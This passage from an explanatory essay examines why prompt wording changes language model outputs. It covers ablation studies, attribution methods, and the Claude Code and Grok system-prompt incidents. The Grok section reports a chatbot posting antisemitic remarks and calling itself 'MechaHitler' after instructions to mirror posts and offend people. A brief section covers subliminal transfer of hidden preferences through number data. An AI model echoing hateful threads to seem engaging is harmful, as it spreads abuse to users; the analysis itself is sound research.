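Here xᵢ is 1 if part i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and βᵢ is its effect. The formula accounted for 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and about 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding terms for combinations of up to four sums raised these figures to about 85% and 80%. Wrong sums mostly lowered the score, but two of them together tended to lower it by less than their separate effects added together.

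The additive formula explains three quarters of the variation, which is a lot for such a simple formula, but it can be badly wrong about a particular prompt. The bare question "3+2=" has a score of exactly 1 by definition, but the formula gives it 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS.

Some of the instructions had surprising effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 3.1 on average, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next" did. Telling the models to add by subtracting the two numbers raised both models' scores a little. The measure may be partly responsible, because it counts a "5" only if it is the first token, so a model that began with "The answer is" would get no credit. Lauziere and colleagues generated only one token per prompt, so their data cannot show whether the measure contributed to these effects. They recorded how each combination of instructions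 changed the score, but not the steps that led to the change.

### The length limits in Claude Code

Companies run ablations on system prompts that are far too long for this kind of exhaustive test. Programmers use Claude Code to have Anthropic's models write and edit software. In the spring of 2026, its users complained for weeks that the answers were getting worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three separate changes that took effect on different dates and affected different groups of users. Because the changes overlapped, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

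One of the changes reduced the default amount of reasoning. Another was a bug that amounted to an accidental ablation. When a conversation had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning from the prompt once, but it kept clearing it every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third was a line added to the system prompt because Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write too much. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. (A tool call is a step such as running a command or opening a file.) Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regression in its evaluations, and released it with the new model on 16 April. During the later investigation, it removed lines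 of the system prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

Anthropic met the first of the four demands on an explanation by showing, on one evaluation, that the line made a difference. It reported the size of the difference as 3%, but didn't say whether that was relative or in percentage points, or how much scores on that evaluation vary when nothing has changed.

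Anthropic did not report how the line did harm. Plausibly, it may have deprived the model of some useful working notes, because Anthropic had noticed that writing more makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, and everything the model writes becomes part of the prompt for its next token. Anthropic reported only the combined effect of the line's two limits. An engineer could begin to test this explanation by removing them separately, because a limit on the final response presumably comes too late to affect code that the model has already written.

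The company clearly failed to meet the fourth demand, prediction, since weeks of testing had led it to expect no harm. The tests may have been sound for the tasks they included, but an ablation doesn't measure the effect on other tasks, and people use a coding tool for a very wide variety of them.

Anthropic also wrote that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but it did not name those changes. The same limits might have been harmless in an older version of the system prompt. A developer at another company therefore can't tell from this case whether a similar line would damage their product.

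Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations of every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, continue line-by-line ablations, and release risky changes gradually. This should catch more similar problems. But removing one line at a time could still miss two lines that do the same harm, as it missed the two instructions to be brief in the invented example.

### Three lines in Grok's system prompt

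xAI gave much less detail about a worse failure. Grok, its chatbot, answers posts on the social network X, and in July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks there and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's account, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that an update had brought in a set of deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the part of the company's statement that deals with the wording. After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI named three lines of the system prompt as the cause:

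- one that told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one that told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response;
- one that told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI claimed to have met the first demand, and it may well have done so. It published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok produced such posts with the lines and how often without them. Nor did xAI say whether one of the three would have been enough, whether all three had to be present, or how they combined with the rest of the prompt. Each of these possibilities calls for a different repair.

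In its statement, xAI said the lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to go along with hateful posts earlier in the same thread. A line about matching the tone of a post could plausibly have the second effect. But xAI's account describes the behaviour in ordinary language, even though it sounds like a list of steps. Removing the lines can't show that anything inside the model corresponds to a core value that another instruction overrode.

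xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Ablating the prompt can't support that distinction. The engineers keep the model fixed and change the prompt, so any difference they find will be due to the prompt. To find out how much the model contributed, they would have to give the same instructions and the same threads to a different model. The Decoder points out that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or about how it shapes the model's behaviour.

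xAI's repair removed the lines and also added new ones, including an instruction to avoid engaging directly when a user seems to be trying to manipulate or provoke Grok. If Grok behaved better afterwards, either change could have been the reason.

A week later xAI reported that Grok 4, when a user asked for its surname, had searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", which had become a joke online. Willison quotes the company as saying it had adjusted the prompts again. This time the word came from search results, so an ablation of the system prompt alone would not have found it.

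### How developers debug their prompts

Most developers have less time and money for this than Anthropic or xAI. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software around prompts. Half had at least eight and a half years of programming experience. Six described what programmers call shotgun debugging, which means trying more or less random changes until the fault goes away. One missed breakpoints, which pause an ordinary program so the programmer can inspect it, and said prompts have "no such mechanism".

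Several developers had run into interactions between parts of a prompt, though they didn't call them that. Some told Liang and colleagues that the model suddenly stopped following older instructions after they added new requirements. The developer who missed breakpoints had seen two changes that worked well separately "become a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons" when her team merged them. Another saved money by collecting small changes and evaluating them together. This measures their joint effect, so if the score falls, the developer still has to find out which change caused it.

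Sometimes a guess works and nobody checks why. One developer wanted code summaries that a sixth grader could understand, but the model wrote too much. The developer added to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the summaries became shorter. An ablation might have shown whether the remark about sixth graders mattered or whether any mention of reading less would have worked.

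Eleven of the 20 participants, including some who had written dozens of prompts, said they were not always confident in their idea of how the model would respond. The interviews date from 2024, and the researchers found many of the participants through their own networks. The researchers expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but they thought finding which part of a prompt caused a fault would remain uncertain because natural language is ambiguous.

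In the more recent *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), Liang, Yang and colleagues listed 50 questions that developers ask while changing a prompt, based on 16 of the earlier interviews and on watching eight people at work. They then surveyed 50 developers and compared the list with the features of 72 tools, including the OpenAI and Anthropic developer platforms as of October 2026.

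Developers in the survey rated how often they ask which part of a prompt might be causing a behaviour. Of those who answered, 88% said often or always, and 85% said a tool to answer the question would be very or extremely helpful. For the question of which part of a change made two versions behave differently, the figures were 83% and 86%. Only developers who had already rated the broader task as frequent or helpful were asked about these questions, so the shares among all developers are probably lower.

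At least one tool offered some help with the first question. Liang, Yang and colleagues counted a general feature as help if it could address a question indirectly, so this doesn't mean any tool could identify the right words. None of the 72 tools addressed the second question, although a developer can answer it by ablation, undoing the parts of a change one at a time and then in pairs. Most developers in the study worked by hand. One copied his notebook for every new version, ran it, and pasted the results into a spreadsheet. He said this would be "insane" with 100 versions.

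No tool addressed why someone had made an earlier change, though 81% of the people who rated that question often or always wanted to know the answer. A developer who inherits a system prompt can remove an odd line and see no difference in any test. The line may be useless, or it may prevent a problem that the tests don't cover and that only the line's author remembers.

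## Why can a small change of wording change the answer?

A developer can think about what even an odd line in a system prompt means. Researchers have tested edits that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as replacing a colon with a dash, and some of these change the answer too.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent formats for a prompt. If the original has the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", another format might put them in capitals, replace the colons, or change the spacing between the two fields. The instruction and the worked examples stay the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random, measured a model's accuracy with each, and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest to get the "spread".

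The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate these gaps.

Sclar and colleagues could not recommend a good format, because a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the loser would win by at least two points in a different format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect for paraphrases, citing an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed the models' ranking.

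### The part that comes from grading

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading rather than the models. Many benchmarks grade multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the permitted options and counting the most probable one as the model's answer, instead of using the answer the model would write. A model that would have written a correct sentence may give every option letter a low probability, and which letter ranks highest then means little. Other benchmarks search the answer for an exact string and mark a correct synonym wrong.

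In one study, researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. They graded the results both in the usual way and with another language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On a set of school science questions, the usual grading gave Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was 28 points with the usual grading and half a point with the language model as judge. The language model's grading also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

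Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of permitted options, so some of the spread they found probably has the same cause. It is hard to say how much, because they tested older models and different prompts. A rigid grader can also be the right choice when software reads the model's answer automatically, since an answer in the wrong form will break the software even if a person would accept the content.

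Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of 300 questions, each with answers to all 12 prompts. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that the wording has minimal impact. But on the other 27%, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right, even though they had switched off random sampling. For a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The 73% may slightly overstate how consistent the models are, because 12 different wrong answers to a question count as agreement.

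Both sides can be right, because average accuracy can stay almost constant across prompts while many individual answers change. Someone who asks why a word changed one answer is asking about the individual answers.

Measurements on newer models are mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing single words lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open models, but padding the prompt with extra text had little effect on Opus's performance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would attend to first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain on both. None of the four showed a reliable shift across 262 rewritten prompts, though the paper says other rewordings might still have an effect.

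More reasoning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family.

The largest recent swing comes from a very small model. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on an approval task phrased four ways. With one phrasing, the model approved 1.2% of the cases it should not have approved, and with two others it approved all of them. But its balanced accuracy was close to 50% with every phrasing, about what guessing would achieve. The model could not do the task, and the wording affected how it failed. With one phrasing it passed almost every case on to someone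 else, and with another it approved everything.

### "Please" and "I order you to"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of a series from the Wharton School, looked at individual questions more closely. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 multiple-choice questions at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". They asked every question 100 times in each wording, at a temperature of 0. (Commercial models often still vary at this setting, probably because of rounding differences between runs.)

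Over all the questions, the choice of wording made little difference. If a question counts as passed when more than half of the answers are right, GPT-4o did about 4 points better with the order, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "please". GPT-4o mini's difference was the only significant one in six comparisons, and it disappeared when Meincke and colleagues required 90 or 100 correct answers out of 100.

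The effect of wording varied widely from question to question. Switching between the two wordings changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, and all 20 are at least 22 points. With 198 questions, some differences will look significant by chance, and the published p-values do not correct for this. Even so, 17 of the 20 would remain significant after a strict correction.

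A benchmark score hides these effects because it is an average. If d(q) is the change in the success rate on question q, the benchmark reports

D = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)) / n

which is zero if one question gains 60 points and another loses 60. The result "politeness has no effect" may then be true of the benchmark and false of both questions.

Meincke and colleagues say the reasons for the effects on particular questions are unclear, but the softmax formula suggests why the effects are so uneven. If a question has two possible answers and the right one scores higher by a margin of m, its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). If "please" lowers the margin from 5 to 4, the probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, which is hard to notice. If "please" lowers the margin by the same amount from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, and the wrong answer becomes the more likely one. GPT-4o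 often guessed on these questions, so many of its margins were small. The formula doesn't explain why "please" would raise the margin on one question and lower it on another.

### General advice about prompts

Studies of tone contradict each other, as one would expect when average effects and samples are small. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, but with only 50 base questions, that is a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same model 570 questions ten times in each tone and found 89.0% for rude prompts and 88.7% for polite ones, with overlapping ranges. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons,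 mostly by small amounts.

*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers wrote eight prompts for GPT-4 and ranked them from rudest to politest. The third prompt had the lowest accuracy, 73.9%, and the fourth had the highest, 79.1%. Politeness is unlikely to explain that gap, because the two prompts were next to each other in the ranking. They presumably differed in other ways, since it is hard to make a sentence ruder without changing its words, length and grammar.

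Another common tip is to tell the model that it is an expert. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, while irrelevant details about the persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases. But *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject groups of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

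Some of the disagreement may depend on what the researchers measured. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open questions and found that expert roles made the answers deeper but less clear. A single overall score would combine the gain in depth with the loss in clarity and show little change. Roles worked best for advice and in fields such as medicine, while plain prompts worked better for explaining concepts.

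A tip that works on average may therefore be a poor guide to a user's next question. A developer can do better by testing a wording on several hundred examples of her own task and keeping it if the average improves. She will have to repeat the test when she changes models. She probably can't leave the choice to the model either. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could write variations of a prompt but not identify which would work best.

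### One added space

Researchers can explain part of the effect in a few cases. The clearest cases involve glitch tokens, entries in a model's vocabulary that cause strange behaviour when they appear in a prompt. Yuxi Li and colleagues, who catalogued such tokens in 2024, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 "What do we know about TheNitrome?" and got an answer that began "Curry is a type of dish". When they put a space between "The" and "Nitrome", the model correctly described Nitrome as a game development studio.

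The two questions look nearly identical to a person, but the model received different integers. "TheNitrome" was a single token in its vocabulary. With the space, the tokenizer produced other tokens, which the model had learned to use. The usual explanation is that the string was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but very rare in the text used to train the model. Training then hardly adjusted the token's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, so it carried little information about Nitrome.

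This goes further than most explanations of a prompt. It identifies the step where things went wrong and predicts that other strings with the same history will also cause trouble. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", another such string, the model wrote "Distribute" instead. The explanation does not cover why one bad embedding led to curry and the other to "Distribute".

Typing errors also change the tokens, because a misspelt word usually breaks into fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) swapped letters in 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, even though it wrote out its reasoning before answering. A person could easily read most of these problems, and the model's training data must contain many typing errors, so the fragments may not fully explain the drop.

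### Numbers that favour animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, changed a model's answer about its favourite animal by telling it that it loved a particular number. They put "You love the number 23" in the system prompt of Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. With the number 087, "owl", which had started at 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. For 12 of the 18 animals they tried, they found a number that worked.

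To find these numbers, they worked in the other direction. They told the model that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked past the obvious answer to see which number had the highest probability. They call such pairs entangled tokens and trace them to the last step of the calculation, in which the model multiplies its final list of numbers, h, by a table with one row u for each token:

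score of token t = u(t) · h

The list has a few thousand entries, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the rows can't all be at right angles. Suppose every row has a length of 1, and the rows for "087" and "owl" have a dot product of 0.2. Moving h by 5 in the direction of the "087" row then raises the score of "087" by 5 and the score of "owl" by 1. That makes "owl" 2.7 times as likely relative to any token whose score did not change.

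The account follows from the model's design, but it requires the prompt to have moved h towards the row for "087", since 087 was in the prompt and not in the answer. The overlap between rows also predicts little of the effect. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared 18 animals with 1,110 numbers. The correlation between the rows' similarity and the number's effect on the animal was 0.19 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and 0.11 in the 70-billion version. In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, the corresponding test found no positive link between numbers and animals.

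Velmurugan also ran each model on two prompts with different numbers. Partway through one run, he replaced the list at the last position with the list from the other run, then let the calculation finish. When the swap was made halfway through the larger model's layers, the preference for an animal followed the copied list closely, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would be complete control. In the smaller model, the coefficient at that depth was 0.04. So much of the number's effect arises well before the last step, at least in the larger model, and a table of output rows doesn't show how.

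Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement to explain subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers from another model with that preference. Here too, entanglement seems to matter less than they first suggested. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that the transfer can happen without entanglement, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that entanglement contributes but is not the main cause.

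### Unreadable prompts that work

If an unrelated number can do some of the work of "You love cats", a whole prompt might be replaceable by text that means nothing to a person. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for such replacements. They took a readable prompt p*, had the model write 100 answers to it, and looked for another prompt p that made the same answers as probable as possible. Their measure of the distance between the two prompts is

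d = average of [log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p)]

over answers to the original. It is zero if the two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of answers. The search algorithm starts from some text, estimates which token swaps would make the answers more probable, tries a selection of them, keeps the best and repeats.

For "Describe the star formation process", it found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. As a comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", means nearly the same as the original but had a distance of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical answer to the original is about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's. (Both ratios are large because small differences multiply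 over every token of a long answer.)

The comparison between the algorithm and GPT-4 somewhat favoured the algorithm, because only the algorithm optimised the measure used to score them. The garbled prompts also include some meaningful words. This one contains "stars", and the garbled counterpart of a prompt about aerating soil contains "aerate soil". Many of the searches started from GPT-4's readable guess, so such words may have come from there.

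The twins also worked on models that weren't used to find them. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found with the open model Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate whether the responses answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of them, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The garbled parts therefore can't all be accidents of Vicuna's weights, though the readable fragments may be much of the reason the twins worked on other models.

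The strange tokens in the twins seem to matter, as well as the readable fragments. Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word, and this generally changed the effect of the twins more than that of the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more order in such strings. They built 208 unreadable ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, continue with exactly the same words as a passage from Wikipedia. They then removed tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same, and tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each one that was left. Four kinds of token emerged:

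- The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually formed a natural link with the start of the continuation.
- About a fifth of the tokens were superfluous, probably because the search had to fill exactly ten places.
- Some were keywords with few possible substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
- Others were fillers, which the model needed in some form but which many unrelated tokens could replace.

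The choice of filler may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. A placeholder for an unknown word could disrupt the calculation in a position where hundreds of other tokens would not. The order of the tokens also mattered, so the strings were more than unordered collections of keywords.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then applied the same procedure to the original Wikipedia passages and could remove 61% of the tokens, on average, without changing the continuation. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury". It still did so without "the Government for", which a reader would probably have picked as the reason for "Treasury". Those words may still have contributed in the full passage, like either of the two instructions to be brief, and removing them may have changed the probabilities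 behind the continuation.

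## Can the influence of each word be given as a score?

Removing words one at a time takes at least one run of the model per word, and the engineer still has to combine the results. Many tools instead calculate an attribution score for every token, a number meant to show how much that token contributed to the answer. They usually display the scores as a heat map, with the highest-scoring words in the darkest colours. Heat maps are easy to read, but two methods can give the same word very different scores, partly because "contributed" can mean several things.

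### Gradients

The algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training can also work out how the probability of "Austin" would respond to a small change in the embedding of "Dallas". If f is the log probability of the answer and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the result is the gradient ∂f/∂eᵢ, a list with one entry for each entry of the embedding. To get a single score, engineers either add up the sizes of the entries or multiply them by the embedding:

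score of token i = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

One run of the model and one pass backwards through its layers give the scores of all the tokens in the prompt.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" is a larger change. A gradient can also understate a word's effect when the model is confident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one word of the prompt raises the right answer's margin over the other from 0 to 5. Under the softmax formula, the word raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 99.3%, a difference of 0.49. But the curve is almost flat at a margin of 5, with a slope of about 0.0066, so multiplying the slope by the margin gives the word a score of only 0.03.

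Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b, often a list of zeros, to the actual embeddings:

score of token i = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂eᵢ at b + α(e − b) dα

In the example, this gives the correct 0.49. The tokens' scores always add up to the difference between the output for the prompt and the output for the baseline. In practice, engineers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 steps in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which makes the method take about 16 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

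The scores depend on the baseline, which has to represent a prompt without the word, much as "Oakland" stood in for "Dallas" earlier. But a list of zeros isn't a word, and neither is a point halfway between zeros and "Dallas", so most of the runs along the path use inputs that the model would never receive.

In longer answers, each output token has its own set of scores, so the sets have to be combined. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates integrated gradients for five of the output tokens by default and averages them.

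### Is attention an explanation?

The model already calculates attention weights as it runs, so they cost almost nothing. The parallel attention operations in a layer are known as heads. With L layers and H heads per layer, the simplest score for token i is the average share of attention it receives from the position that produces the answer:

score of token i = (1 / LH) Σ aᵢ, summed over all layers and heads

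A word can receive a large share of attention and still have little influence on the answer. The share multiplies the token's value vector, which may contain nothing relevant to the answer, and later layers may not use the information that attention has moved. Each position also soon holds a mixture of information from several words, so when the shares are averaged, one word's score may include another's contribution.

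In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), they found that attention weights didn't correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better.

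Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the paper *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the original weights can still be one valid explanation among several, even if other weights lead to the same output. They also objected that a trained model might never produce the altered weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed that heads differ in how useful they are. They gave a model a report on an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. So instead of averaging, they learned a coefficient θ for each head:

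score of token i = Σ θ aᵢ, summed over all layers and heads

They chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects of ablations on 2,000 examples, with 32 ablations each. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. On summaries and questions about documents, the method did about as well as running many ablations on every new prompt. A plain average of the weights did quite badly for one of the two models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini.

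These results support a position between the two sides. Attention weights contain enough information to predict which parts of a prompt matter, but an engineer who just averages them can't tell whether the resulting scores are accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed ablations to learn which attention heads to rely on, and their scores are best understood as predictions of what an ablation would show, made with less computation.

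### Averaging over many ablations

Other methods combine the results of many ablations. The best known uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a prompt, an engineer starts with none of the words, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the output. She repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each word.

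The two instructions to be brief can be added in only two orders. If "Answer in one sentence" comes first, it raises the chance of a short answer by 0.74. If it comes second, it adds 0.02. Its Shapley value is therefore (0.74 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.38. For "Be brief", the increases are 0.73 and 0.01, which average 0.37. The two values add up to 0.75, the full effect of having both instructions. Deleting them one at a time gave only 0.02 and 0.01.

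For n words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when the prompt contains only the words in S. An exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs, so software such as SHAP works from a sample. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even this can take too much computation for long texts.

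Shapley values divide the credit sensibly, but no edit the engineer could make has an effect of 0.38. The real effect depends on whether "Be brief" is already in the prompt.

Another approach is to remove random selections of words and fit an additive formula to the results, like the one that Lauziere and colleagues used for their sums. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, does this for a single input and gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. It chooses the numbers w to make this total as small as possible:

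Σ k(v) × [ f(v) − w₀ − w₁v₁ − … − wₙvₙ ]²

Here vᵢ is 1 if word i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, k(v) is larger for prompts closer to the original, and wᵢ is the score of word i. ContextCite, an earlier method from Cohen-Wang's group, also uses a linear formula but pushes most scores to zero, so it picks out only a few parts of the prompt. Implementations of this approach typically use 32 to 256 runs per prompt.

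*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the prompt changes. This doesn't require output probabilities, so the method can work with models that return only text.

With equal weights on all four versions of the prompt, the best linear formula again gives the two instructions scores of 0.38 and 0.37, with a starting value of 0.38. These add up to 1.13, which is an impossible value for the chance of a short answer when both instructions are present. All four of the formula's predictions are off by 0.18 because the two effects overlap.

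### Two words that cancel each other

In the redundancy example, Shapley values and linear formulas at least show that both instructions matter. They can fail completely when words cancel each other. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model reports the probability that the sentence is negative, with these idealised results:

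| Words in the sentence | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 |
| Only "never" | 1 |
| Only "fails" | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Adding "never" first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Its Shapley value, the average of these two effects, is therefore zero, and the same is true of "fails". The best linear formula also gives both words a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 in every case. Yet adding or removing either word always reverses the answer. A heat map would leave both words blank, and a reader would conclude that they had no effect on the output.

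Deleting one word at a time from the full sentence does reveal the effect here, although it failed for the two instructions to be brief. Neither method is better in general, and researchers have proved related limits for whole families of scores. The numbers from a real model would be less tidy. Kang and colleagues report that methods with one score per word scored both "never" and "fails" as making the review positive, so a reader might think the model took "fails" as praise.

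### Scores for groups of words

An engineer can avoid this problem by giving scores to groups of words as well. Kang and colleagues write the output as a sum with one term for every possible group T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

S is the set of words still in the prompt, and |S∩T| is how many of them belong to T. The term for a group T has size F(T) and changes sign each time one of the group's words enters or leaves the prompt. For "never" and "fails", the formula has only two nonzero terms, a constant of ½ and a score of −½ for the pair. The single words still score zero, but with the pair's score included, the formula gives all four outputs exactly. For the two instructions to be brief, the pair's score is −0.18, equal in size to the linear formula's errors.

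The difficulty is the number of groups, since a prompt of 100 words has about 75 million groups of exactly five words. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few groups matter much, and use an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Their method, SPEX, can handle inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences. For 100 words and groups of up to five, it takes roughly 20,000 runs.

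*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of words has a large score, the slightly smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the strongest groups, more than 80% of the subsets with one member missing also had large scores. ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which find such patterns efficiently, to the outputs for masked prompts, then calculates the group scores from the trees. About 200 scores were enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a film review or an image with a caption nearly as well as the full set.

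In tests on film reviews, questions about text, and captioned images, with models including Llama-3.1-8B, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new maskings about 15% to 25% better than a linear formula with one score per word. The linear formula stopped improving after a certain number of runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that interactions between words account for a real part of these models' behaviour. In the earlier SPEX tests, SHAP did much worse than the linear formula, and its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average output every time. Shapley values are designed to divide up a total rather than to predict outputs, so this result is a warning against using them to predict what an edit will do.

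The pattern that makes ProxySPEX efficient doesn't hold for "never" and "fails", which matter as a pair but not individually. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did worse on such interactions. An engineer who suspects that two words cancel each other would do better to test the four versions directly.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. They asked the model whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most harmful scores. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" were harmful as a group.

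They suggest that the model had overlearned the original puzzle. The four words are typical of that puzzle, and together they give an engineer a better idea of what to rewrite than "trolley" alone does. But the scores describe how the output depends on the words and contain no information about training, so the overlearning explanation remains a guess.

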